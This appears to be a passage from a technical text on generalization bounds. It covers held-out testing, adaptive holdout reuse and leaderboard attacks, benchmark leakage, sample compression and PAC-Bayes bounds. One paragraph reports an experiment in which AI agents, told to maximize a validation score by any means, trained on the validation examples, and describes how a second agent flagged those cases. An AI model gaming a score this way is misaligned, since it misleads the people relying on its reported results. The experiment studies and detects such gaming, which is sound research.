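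They held because the classifier overfit only slightly. At n = 50 its training error was on average only about 0.02 too low, much less than the Hoeffding width of 0.17. The same width would be useless for a one-nearest-neighbor rule.

Among the proven bounds, cross-validation clearly gives the best one. The Hölder–Hoeffding bound combines the folds without assuming anything about their dependence. With equal folds, it reduces to the bound of Blum and colleagues, whose width is √5 times the ordinary one. However, it covers the average of the five fold models, while the VC bound covers the model trained on all the data.

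### Auxiliary models

Sometimes the loss contains a quantity the analyst has to estimate. Suppose a hospital wants to predict the outcome of a treatment, but only some patients came back for a follow-up, and older patients came back less often. To correct for this, the analyst weights each returning patient by 1/g(x), where g(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x returns. The analyst doesn't know g, so they fit a model ĝ to the records and then train the predictor f with weights 1/ĝ(x).

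If both fits use the same records, the weight on each patient depends on all the patients through ĝ, so a bound for f that assumes a fixed loss no longer applies. One remedy is a bound that holds simultaneously for every f in its class and every g the analyst might have fitted. This may require a very large class if ĝ comes from a flexible method.

Splitting the data removes the second requirement. The analyst fits ĝ on one part and trains f on the other. Given the first part, ĝ is a fixed function and the weighted loss is a fixed loss, so the ordinary bounds for f apply however rich the class that ĝ came from. Cross-fitting then swaps the parts, so every record contributes to both fits but no record's weight comes from a model trained on it. With k folds, dividing δ among them adds only a ln k term.

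Van der Laan separates the excess error of f into the statistical error of training under the estimated loss and the error from using ĝ in place of g. Cross-fitting deals with the first error. The second depends on how accurate ĝ is, and no way of dividing the data will make up for an inaccurate ĝ.

Cross-fitting isn't always needed. In a randomized study, the analyst may know g by design and not have to estimate it. When g is estimated, van der Laan proves that fitting both models on the same data can give the same rate as knowing g, if f comes from a suitably smooth class and the class for g satisfies a "Donsker-type" condition. Roughly, this condition means that the class for g is small enough for chaining to give a simultaneous bound of order 1/√n. Splitting the data is a way to avoid needing such a bound, so the analyst can skip the split when the bound is available.

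### Certifying the model trained on everything

All held-out bounds are open to the objection that, after the test, most people retrain on the full data set and use the new model, which nobody has tested. More data usually helps, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it did. A training program could, in principle, work well on 8,000 examples and return a useless model on 10,000.

The learner can avoid the problem by using the model it tested, or by choosing a fold model at random, as Blum and colleagues do. Either way, it gives up the model trained on all the data. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify this full-data model by comparing it with the fold models.

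1. Let f be the model trained on all n examples and fⱼ the model trained without fold j.
2. On any example, f can be wrong only if fⱼ is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence L(f) ≤ L(fⱼ) + P(f and fⱼ disagree).
3. Fold j is held-out data for fⱼ, so it gives an upper bound on L(fⱼ).
4. Fold j can't be used to measure the disagreement, because f trained on it. That takes new inputs, but no labels.
5. A union bound over the folds lets the learner report the smallest of the k results.

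The proof requires that the new inputs be independent of the sample and come from the same distribution. In the main experiments, they are the standard test images, which no model trained on. The random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, must be fixed in advance, so a team that tries several random seeds and keeps the best certificate has to account for every seed it tried. The same goes for the training recipe, because if somebody tuned it on all the training images, fold j had some influence on fⱼ.

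For the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 data set, the certificate is 12.4% at 95% confidence, and the test error is 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the certificate is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. Göring and colleagues know of no earlier certificate on CIFAR-100 that gives any information about an unmodified network.

Much of the slack is avoidable, because step 3 tests a simpler classifier instead of fⱼ and then adds the rate at which the two disagree. The simpler classifier takes a vote among the nearest training images, as represented in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 the vote errs on 5.7% of the held-out images and disagrees with the network on 1.8%, and the fold and full models disagree on 1.2% of the new images. These rates add up to 8.7%, and most of the remaining distance to the 12.4% bound is the allowance for sampling error. Testing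 the vote helps diagnose what the network has learned, but it can only loosen the bound. If fⱼ errs on, say, 5% of its held-out images, testing it directly would give a bound of about 8%.

The test images in this experiment also have labels, and using them to apply Hoeffding's inequality to f itself gives 5.5% without any fold models. So the method is worth its k extra training runs only when new inputs are plentiful but labels for them are scarce.

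Even then, the certificate for f is never lower than the one for fⱼ, although f is usually the better model, because the proof counts every disagreement between them as a possible mistake by f. When training is unstable, this can put the certificate far above the test error. For example, a small vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, has a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 but a certificate of 99.3%, because leaving out a fifth of the data changes 35.4% of its predictions.

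## Using the same held-out data repeatedly

The held-out bound covers K models that the learner fixes without looking at the held-out data. In practice, a team tests a model, sees the score, changes something and tests again. The second model depends on the held-out data through the first score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it, even if nobody sees a held-out example. Statisticians call such tests adaptive.

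Some guarantee is still possible because each score gives only limited information. From here on, let n be the number of held-out examples. If each prediction is right or wrong, a score can take only n + 1 values, so k tests have at most (n+1)ᵏ possible histories. Once the team's procedure and its random choices are fixed, each history leads to one next model. A union bound over the histories gives a width of about √(k ln(n+1)/(2n)). For k models fixed in advance, the width is about √(ln k/(2n)), so choosing models adaptively moves k outside the logarithm. A simple attack shows that errors nearly as large as the adaptive width can occur.

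### A high score from coin tosses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboard of a prediction contest. Suppose the n hidden labels are fair coin tosses, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. The attacker submits k random lists of predictions, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote on each example.

1. The accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The lists above 50% exceed it by 0.8 standard deviations on average, so a kept list is right on any given example with probability 1/2 + 0.40/√n.
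2. About k/2 lists vote on each example. The correct label leads by 0.40k/√n votes on average, and the standard deviation of this lead is about √(k/2).
3. The lead is therefore 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations above zero. For k well below n, the majority is right with probability of about 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n).

With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the vote scores about 61%, while the best random list scores only about 52.6%. For 1,001 models fixed in advance, the bound would allow a gap of at most 3.5 points at 95% confidence. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to make the bound fail.

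Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is still of order √(k/n) when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the labels are coin tosses and the 10,000 features are pure noise. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. They keep 500 features whose correlation with the label has the same sign on both parts and is at least one standard deviation from zero, then let these features vote. The held-out accuracy is over 63%. The calculation above gives this figure if we replace 0.8 standard deviations with 1.5, the average for features that meet these conditions.

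### The price of k tests

Suppose we want all k scores to be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1−δ. If all the models are fixed in advance, the finite-class bound requires ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) examples, which is 2,120 for k = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05.

The textbook remedy for adaptive tests is to use a fresh piece of data for each one. A model may depend on all the earlier pieces but not on its own, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Each piece has only n/k examples, however, so the total must be

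n = k ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²),

or 2.12 million examples for the same 1,000 tests. For a given n, the width grows like √k, apart from the logarithm. (*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) states the version for unequal pieces, in which the failure probability is at most twice the sum of exp(−2nⱼε²) over the pieces.)

The third option is to reuse all the data but add random noise to each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that each of k adaptive answers is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1−β if

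n ≥ C √k ln(1/β)^1.5 / ε^2.5,

for some constant C. Setting β = δ/k covers all k answers at once. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved this to order √k/ε², up to logarithms. They also note that exact scores are safe only when n is at least of order k/ε².

### Why noise helps

Less accurate answers can lead to more accurate conclusions because noise weakens the attack. Each list the attacker keeps is very slightly correlated with the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these correlations. If the organizer adds noise with a standard deviation s much larger than 1/(2√n), whether the attacker keeps a list depends mostly on the noise, and the false gain shrinks to about 0.11√k/(ns). In the example with 4,000 labels and 1,000 lists, noise with a standard deviation of 2 points reduces the gain from 11 points to about 4. If we set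 s = ε and require the gain to be at most ε, n must be at least 0.11√k/ε², which has the same form as the general result.

The proof for arbitrary analysts uses differential privacy, a condition invented to protect the privacy of people whose records are in a database. A randomized procedure satisfies it with parameter α if replacing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^α.

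1. The analyst sees only the noisy scores, so any model ĥ they build from these scores also satisfies the condition.
2. Replace the i-th held-out example with a new draw and build the model again. The old i-th example is a fresh one for this second model, so the second model's expected loss on it is its expected true error. By the privacy condition, the first model's expected loss on the same example is within a factor of e^α of that. Averaging over i, the expected sample error and true error of ĥ differ by at most e^α − 1.
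3. One example changes a score by at most 1/n, so noise of size ε gives each answer an α of about 1/(nε). Over k answers the total grows only like √k/(nε), provided that we allow the condition to fail with a tiny probability. Keeping this total below ε again requires n of order √k/ε².

Step 2 bounds only an average. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gets a bound that holds with high probability by using an imagined sample that resembles a ghost sample. After the analyst has finished, the proof redraws the held-out data from its conditional distribution given all the answers. This leaves the joint distribution of data and answers unchanged, so answers that were close to the original sample averages are also close to the redrawn ones. The answers must then be close to the mean of the redrawn averages, which privacy keeps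 close to the true values.

Adding noise has had little effect on practice. According to Jung and colleagues, earlier versions of the theorem beat using fresh pieces of data only for enormous data sets. Their proof improves the constants, which greatly reduces the data set size required. The √k factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

### Answering only when something is wrong

An analyst whose models mostly don't overfit doesn't need a new held-out estimate for every test. In the 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that compares a model's training error with its held-out error. If the two differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, it returns the training error. Otherwise it returns the held-out error with noise added and deducts one from a budget B, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

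With probability at least 1−δ, all the answers are within ε of the truth until the analyst has submitted B models whose training error is wrong by more than ε/2. This requires n of order

(ln(k/δ)/ε²) · min( B, √(B ln(ln(k/δ)/ε)) ).

So the total number of tests appears only inside logarithms, and the number of examples required depends mostly on how many models overfit. The constants are large, though. With the first term in the minimum, the theorem requires 1,536·B·ln(4k/δ)/ε² examples. For k = 1,000 tests, a budget of B = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 69 million, compared with 2.12 million when each test uses a fresh piece of data. Thresholdout needs fewer examples only when there are more than about 32,000 tests.

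Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use. In the experiment with noise features, they used a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise than the proof requires, and the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. When they made 20 of the features informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder

A contest organizer needs even less, because a leaderboard has to be right only about the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder therefore stores the lowest error it has reported and compares each new submission's error with it. If the new error is lower by more than a step η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old number.

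To bound the error of the leaderboard, we count the possible histories as before:

1. Each improvement lowers the reported error by at least η, so there are at most 1/η + 1 improvements, however many submissions arrive.
2. To describe a history, it is enough to list which submissions were improvements and what the Ladder reported for each. An improvement has at most k possible positions and 1/η + 1 possible values. Blum and Hardt's count comes to at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) histories.
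3. Each history determines the next submission. A union bound over all of them, plus η for the step and the rounding, shows that with probability at least 1−δ the reported error is always within

η + √( ((1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

of the lowest true error submitted so far. Reducing η makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best choice is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and so is the resulting bound.

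With 4,000 labels and 95% confidence, the best choice of η guarantees an error of at most 0.22 for 1,000 submissions and 0.26 for a million. These bounds are weak, but if the leaderboard reported exact scores, the attacker could recover practically every label by submitting a million random lists. Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can have an error of smaller order than √(ln k/n), even when all the submissions are fixed in advance.

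The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. If a participant controls M accounts, the Ladder needs about M/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

Reporting only whether a submission is a new record gives a tighter bound. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) allows 50 tests and at most seven records, counting the first submission as one. The seventh record has at most C(49,6), or about 14 million, possible histories. On 5,000 examples at 95% confidence, the bound's width is 0.024 for the first record and 0.047 for the seventh. For 50 models fixed in advance, the width would be 0.028.

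### Whether reuse does harm in practice

Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014, citing blogs and user forums, that contests run by the company Kaggle frequently showed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. Two larger studies in 2019 were much more reassuring.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures for collecting images to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Existing models were less accurate on both, but according to Bertran and colleagues the results suggest that adaptive reuse was not the main cause. If reuse had been the main cause, we would expect some models to have gained much more from it than others, and the ranking to change on new images. But the ranking stayed remarkably consistent, as *AI Competitions Provide the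 Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. This is good evidence about how the models compare, but weaker evidence about their absolute accuracy, because even a careful copy of the original procedure can produce somewhat harder images, and nobody can fully separate such a shift from a small effect of reuse.

Kaggle divides each contest's hidden test set into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the two parts had the same distribution, so a distribution shift could not mask overfitting or be mistaken for it.

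Blum and Hardt examined a contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions to predict the quality of photos. The public part had 3,600 examples and the private part 8,400. For the top 50 submissions, errors were slightly higher on the public part than on the private part, whereas overfitting would have made them lower. The difference was within the normal variation between random splits. In a yes-or-no contest with a public part of the same size, an attacker with 1,785 random lists of answers could fake a gain of about 15 points in the public score.

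Several explanations have been proposed for the difference between the attack and ordinary practice. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Bertran and colleagues review two other explanations. One is that competing models make very similar predictions, so there are fewer distinguishable candidates. The other is that reuse reveals less when there are many label classes. Arora and Zhang use description length, the number of bits needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If the description is short, the finite-class bound covers the model no matter how many tests came before it.

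Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation with AI agents, which, unlike people, can start again with no memory of earlier scores. On eight data sets, including text and images, one agent tried up to several hundred changes to a training program and saw a validation score after each. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). At 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new record, the second came within 5% of its performance or beat it. The first agent's validation results also stayed close to its results on data it never used. A fully general bound for such summaries is loose, with a width of about 0.20 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples.

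Reuse is sometimes harmful, however. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed automated searches for good training settings and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of the runs. In the others, overfitting was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings worse than the defaults.

### Language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models often report a score for each of several tasks, which weakens the protection that the Ladder gives. Suppose three models, submitted in order, have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. If the tasks count equally, the third model does not set a record. But if users can choose the weights, each model is the best under some choice. More submissions can then change what the leaderboard reports, so there are more possible leaderboard histories to count.

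Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how many test examples are needed to track the best score under every weighting of d criteria. For fixed accuracy and confidence, this number grows like ln k if d is fixed. Once d reaches a constant multiple of ln k, the number grows like √k, the same as for general adaptive tests.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Every submission but the last was a random "router", which sends each prompt to one of two language models. The last was a majority vote over the routers. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The table gives the 90th percentile, across runs, of the gap between scores on the reused and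 fresh test data, and how often the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on the fresh data.

| Benchmark | Gap in points, overall records only | Gap in points, task scores | False winner, overall records only | False winner, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

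These attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, all made only to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. But the reassuring results from Kaggle come from leaderboards with a single score, so they may not apply here.

### When the test data leak into training

A language model can also get a misleading score because its training data included the test questions. Unlike adaptive reuse, this makes the model depend directly on the test examples, so the held-out bound fails at the first test, and neither noise nor the Ladder can repair it.

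The effect can be large. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on public test data from the HELM Lite benchmark. One scored 96.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the best model on the official leaderboard scored 80.9%.

Bertran and colleagues produced leaks on purpose by giving their agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. A second agent, given only a short summary and the training data, could not reproduce these gains. Flagging the checkpoints where it failed caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

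Organizers can prevent most leaks by keeping the test examples secret, but secrecy doesn't stop the majority-vote attack, which needs nothing except the scores.

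## Letting the data both choose and test: sample compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A held-out test requires the learner to choose the test examples before training. Sample compression bounds let the learner choose them after training, provided that the final hypothesis depends on only a few examples. PAC-Bayes bounds use every example for both choosing and testing, but they bound an average error over many hypotheses.

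### Rebuilding a hypothesis from a few examples

Suppose a learner looks at all n examples and returns a hypothesis that a fixed procedure can rebuild from only k of them. The other n−k examples influence the result only through the choice of those k, and a union bound over the possible choices can account for this. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea in 1986.

Let I be a set of k positions in the sample, and let h_I be the hypothesis that the procedure builds from the examples at those positions.

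1. Fix I before drawing the sample. Then h_I depends only on the k examples in I, and the other n−k are independent of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average loss is too low by √(ln(1/δ′)/(2(n−k))) or more with probability at most δ′.
2. There are C(n,k) possible sets I of size k, so give each an equal share of the failure probability.
3. The learner doesn't know in advance how many examples it will need. Dividing δ equally among the n values of k from 0 to n−1 adds ln n.

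With probability at least 1−δ, every set I of every size k below n satisfies

L(h_I) ≤ (average loss of h_I on the other n−k examples) + √( (ln C(n,k) + ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n−k)) ).

The union bound only requires the sets of positions to be fixed in advance, and they are, even though the hypotheses h_I depend on the sample.

For n = 10,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of k examples. The three logarithms are 77.0, 9.2 and 3.0, and the width is √(89.2/19,980) ≈ 0.067. Knowing k in advance would reduce it only to 0.063. The width grows quickly with k, to 0.17 for k = 100 and 0.43 for k = 1,000. The one-nearest-neighbor rule generally needs all n examples, which leaves none to test it.

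If h_I makes no errors on the other n−k examples, then instead of Hoeffding's inequality we can use the fact that a rule with true error ε gets all n−k right with probability at most exp(−ε(n−k)). The true error is then at most 89.2/9,990 ≈ 0.0089.

Compression also works well on the CDF problem, because a single observation is enough to rebuild a threshold placed at that observation.

1. F̂ changes only at observations, so in each direction the largest gap between F̂ and F occurs at an observation or just below one.
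2. For each observation Xᵢ, the other n−1 observations are a fair test of the hypotheses "X ≤ Xᵢ" and "X < Xᵢ".
3. Including Xᵢ itself in the average changes it by at most 1/n.
4. A union bound over n observations and two directions gives a failure probability of at most 2n·exp(−2(n−1)(0.1 − 1/n)²), which is below 0.05 from n = 518.

Only the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with its 185 observations, did better on this problem.

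### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) learns linear rules. If there are linear rules that label every example correctly, the SVM picks the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest examples. This distance is the margin, γ. The examples nearest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine the rule. If we delete any of the other examples and retrain, we get the same rule.

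According to *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020), the rule can be rebuilt from at most r²/γ² support vectors, where r is the radius of a ball containing the inputs. With r = 1 and a margin of γ = 0.31, ten examples are enough, however many features there are. The bound above then applies with k = 10, and the learner doesn't have to set any data aside.

A learner could instead fix one split in advance, training on the first ten examples and testing on the other 9,990. The width would be only 0.012, but ten arbitrary examples are a poor training set. The SVM uses all 10,000 to find ten that matter, and the union bound over the possible choices increases the width to 0.067. A held-out test reaches that width with about 340 examples, so a learner that can spare 4% of its data gets a tighter bound from an ordinary split. The advantage of the compression bound is that it applies to the SVM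 trained on all the data.

Most data sets are not perfectly separable. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) handles this by training an SVM that tolerates some errors, removing the examples it misclassifies, and using the support vectors of what remains as the compression set. The removed examples still count as errors in the test. A tuning parameter controls how many errors the SVM tolerates, and tolerating more usually leaves a wider margin and fewer support vectors. The learner can try any number of values without loosening the bound, because each value only selects another compression set and the bound already covers every set.

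The bound for SVMs on separable data can be improved a good deal. A compression scheme is stable if deleting examples outside the compression set never changes the result, as with the SVM. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) shows that stable schemes avoid a logarithmic factor that compression schemes in general can't avoid. A short argument explains why:

1. Cut the sample into 2k equal blocks by position. The k support vectors lie in at most k of them.
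2. Pick k blocks that contain all the support vectors. By stability, an SVM trained on these blocks alone returns the same rule.
3. The other k blocks, half of the sample, are therefore a fair test.
4. The union bound has to cover only the C(2k,k) ways of picking k blocks, which is less than 4ᵏ and doesn't depend on n.

For k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose the blocks, compared with 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose the examples. The bound on the true error falls from 0.0089 to 0.0049, even though only half of the sample is left for testing.

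This settled a long-standing question. The earlier construction with points on a circle shows that the logarithm is unavoidable for a general linear rule with no errors on the sample. But that construction concerns the worst such rule, which the SVM doesn't return. The SVM achieves the optimal sample complexity for linear rules, which had not been proved before for any learner that always returns a linear rule.

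*Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (2026) bounds the true error directly in terms of the margin γ. With probability at least 1−δ, an SVM that separates the sample has a true error of at most 648(r²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n. The constant 648 makes this bound much weaker than the one from the block argument for practical sample sizes, and in the example the bound is 0.87.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

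The Occam's razor bound for a hypothesis h contains the term ln(1/π(h)), which is infinite for most hypotheses in an uncountable class. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by letting the learner choose a distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one. McAllester offered them in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) as an alternative to the VC dimension that works for any class and any prior.

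A prior π is a probability distribution over H that the analyst fixes before seeing the sample. A posterior ρ is any distribution over H and may depend on the sample. The bound concerns a randomized rule that draws a new h from ρ for each prediction. L(ρ) and L̂(ρ,S) denote the averages of L(h) and L̂(h,S) over draws of h from ρ.

According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), McAllester chose the name because π resembles the prior in Bayesian statistics. The resemblance is loose, since the prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs and the posterior doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule.

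The price of a posterior is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over draws of h from ρ.

If ρ is the prior restricted to a set with prior mass q, the divergence is ln(1/q). For a single hypothesis it is ln(1/π(h)), the same as in the Occam's razor bound. We also need the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

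The PAC-Bayes-kl bound, due to Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer, says that with probability at least 1−δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl( L̂(ρ,S) ‖ L(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p−q)², the gap is at most √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)). For a posterior that covers 1% of the prior, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.025. If the sample error is 0.05, the resulting upper bound on the true error is about 0.075, while solving the kl bound exactly gives 0.062.

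The proof uses neither a list of hypotheses nor a union bound:

1. For one fixed h, the mean of exp(n·kl(L̂(h,S)‖L(h))) over samples is at most 2√n, as Maurer showed in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.
2. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds when we also average over h drawn from π. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ, the prior average of the exponential is at most 2√n/δ.
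3. For any function f and any ρ, the ρ-average of f is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the π-average of exp(f). This is a fact about distributions that involves no chance, so it covers every ρ at once. Apply it to f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h,S)‖L(h)).
4. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the divergences.

When ρ is a single hypothesis, the term ln(2√n) widens the bound without any benefit. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and 10,000 examples, it raises the width from 0.022 to 0.028. In *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, Wu and Seldin (2022) call it a long-standing open question whether PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce this term. Guan and colleagues remove it for finite classes with a uniform prior, where a variant of the method recovers the Occam's razor bound.

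### All posteriors, but not all hypotheses

In the birthday problem with 2,000 students, let π be uniform over all 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign "even" or "odd" to the students, and let ρ be uniform over the assignments that match a sample of 1,000 draws. The draws reach about 787 different students, so KL(ρ‖π) is about 787·ln 2, or 546. The sample error is zero, and with 95% confidence the bound puts L(ρ), the average error under ρ, below about 0.42. The actual value is about 0.30.

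This bound is informative, although the VC bound for the same class is not. That is possible because the PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average true error under each posterior, not the error of every hypothesis. For example, one assignment in the posterior has zero sample error but is wrong about all 1,213 unseen students, so its true error is 0.61, well above 0.42. The bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors, including any that the learner picks after seeing the data.

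A bound on the average error is not enough when the prediction should be the same on every run. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of a breast cancer diagnosis. A simple remedy is to let the hypotheses vote, weighted by ρ. When the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the weight are wrong, so the vote's true error is at most 2L(ρ).

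Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation. For any single rule h, let a be the average error of ρ on the inputs that h gets right, and b its average error on those that h gets wrong. If a and b differ, then

L(h) = (L(ρ) − a) / (b − a).

For the vote, b is at least 1/2 and a is at least 0, which recovers the factor of 2. Better lower bounds on a and b tighten the bound on the vote's error. With L(ρ) = 0.10, a = 0.02 and b = 0.6, the error is 0.14, whereas the factor of 2 only guarantees at most 0.20. Their bounds were up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, though accuracy was sometimes lower.

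A PAC-Bayes bound can be vacuous for a learner that returns a single rule instead of a distribution over rules. For example, if the learner outputs the sample average of normally distributed data, KL(ρ‖π) is infinite for every prior. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, divide the sample into blocks and measure how much the output depends on each block separately. Given only one block, the output is still random because the rest of the sample is, so the divergence can be finite. The resulting bound limits the expected gap, and they prove that in general it has no high-probability counterpart of similar strength. When their bound shrinks like 1/√n, a version with the usual logarithmic dependence on δ may shrink no faster than 1/ln n.

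### From each hypothesis to most hypotheses

McAllester's quantifier reversal lemma offers another way to see how much a fixed-hypothesis bound can give without a union bound. It turns "for every h, with high probability" into "with high probability, for most h". The basic version takes three lines:

1. Call h bad on S if L(h) − L̂(h,S) exceeds √(ln(1/(αδ))/(2n)). By Hoeffding's inequality, each fixed h is bad with probability at most αδ.
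2. Averaging over π, the expected prior mass of the bad hypotheses is at most αδ.
3. By Markov's inequality, this mass reaches α with probability at most δ.

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the width is 0.019. So with 95% confidence, less than 1% of the prior mass belongs to hypotheses with a larger gap. We can't tell from this argument which hypotheses those are, and a learner that searches for a low sample error may well find one. If H has M equally weighted hypotheses, setting α = 1/M ensures, with the same confidence, that no hypothesis has a gap larger than the width, which is the finite-class bound.

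The full lemma covers every α at once by replacing αδ with (αβδ)^(1/(1−β)), for any β between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. In the proof, each h with a positive gap gets the score p = exp(−2n·gap²), and every other h gets the score 1. For a fixed h, the score is at most t with probability at most t, so the mean of p^(β−1) is at most 1/β. Applying Markov's inequality first to samples and then to hypotheses completes the proof. With β = 0.1, the replacement increases the width at α = 0.01 from 0.019 to 0.023.

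Covering every α lets the analyst choose a set of hypotheses after seeing the data. If the set has a prior mass of 1%, using α = 0.001 shows that at least 90% of it, by prior mass, has a gap of at most 0.026. A set with less prior mass needs a smaller α, and the squared width grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The divergence in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound widens that bound in the same way when the posterior concentrates on a small part of the prior.

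### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior that favors good hypotheses makes the divergence small, but few analysts know in advance which ones are good. Ambroladze and colleagues proposed in 2007 to split the sample into S₁ and S₂, learn the prior on S₁, and compute the bound on S₂. The theorem applies unchanged because the prior doesn't depend on S₂, and the posterior can still use all the data.

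The drawback is that n in the bound now counts only the examples in S₂. Suppose that a fixed prior gives a divergence of 2,000 with 10,000 examples, for a width of 0.32. If half of the data goes into the prior and the divergence falls to 200, the width is 0.14. If the divergence falls only to 1,200, the width is 0.35, which is worse than without the split. An equal split tightens the bound only if it cuts the divergence by more than half, and Ambroladze and colleagues found that it doesn't always do so.

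At one extreme, the learner learns only from S₁ and sets ρ = π. The divergence is then zero, S₂ is a held-out sample, and the result is the held-out bound with an additional ln(2√n) term.

Mhammedi and colleagues got more out of the same split in 2019. They also train a reference rule h* on S₁, and write

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − L(h*)] + L(h*).

The second term needs only a held-out bound for one rule. The bracketed term is the excess loss. On each example, the difference between the losses of h and h* is −1, 0 or 1, and it is mostly 0 if the two rules usually agree. Its variance is then small, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take variance into account. Wu and Seldin's split-kl inequality exploits the small variance by applying the kl bound separately to how often the difference is 1 and how often it is −1.

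Suppose that h is also fixed and that the two rules disagree on 2% of 10,000 test examples, with each rule right on half of those. At 95% confidence, the split-kl inequality shows that the excess loss of h is below 0.005, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.024.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

A PAC-Bayes bound with an informed prior doesn't use the evidence in S₁ about how good that prior is. A prior trained on a hundred examples enters the bound in the same way as one trained on ten thousand. Updating the prior several times doesn't help, since the bound is still evaluated on only the last part of the data.

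Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, solve this with a different decomposition:

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − c·L(π)] + c·L(π), with c between 0 and 1.

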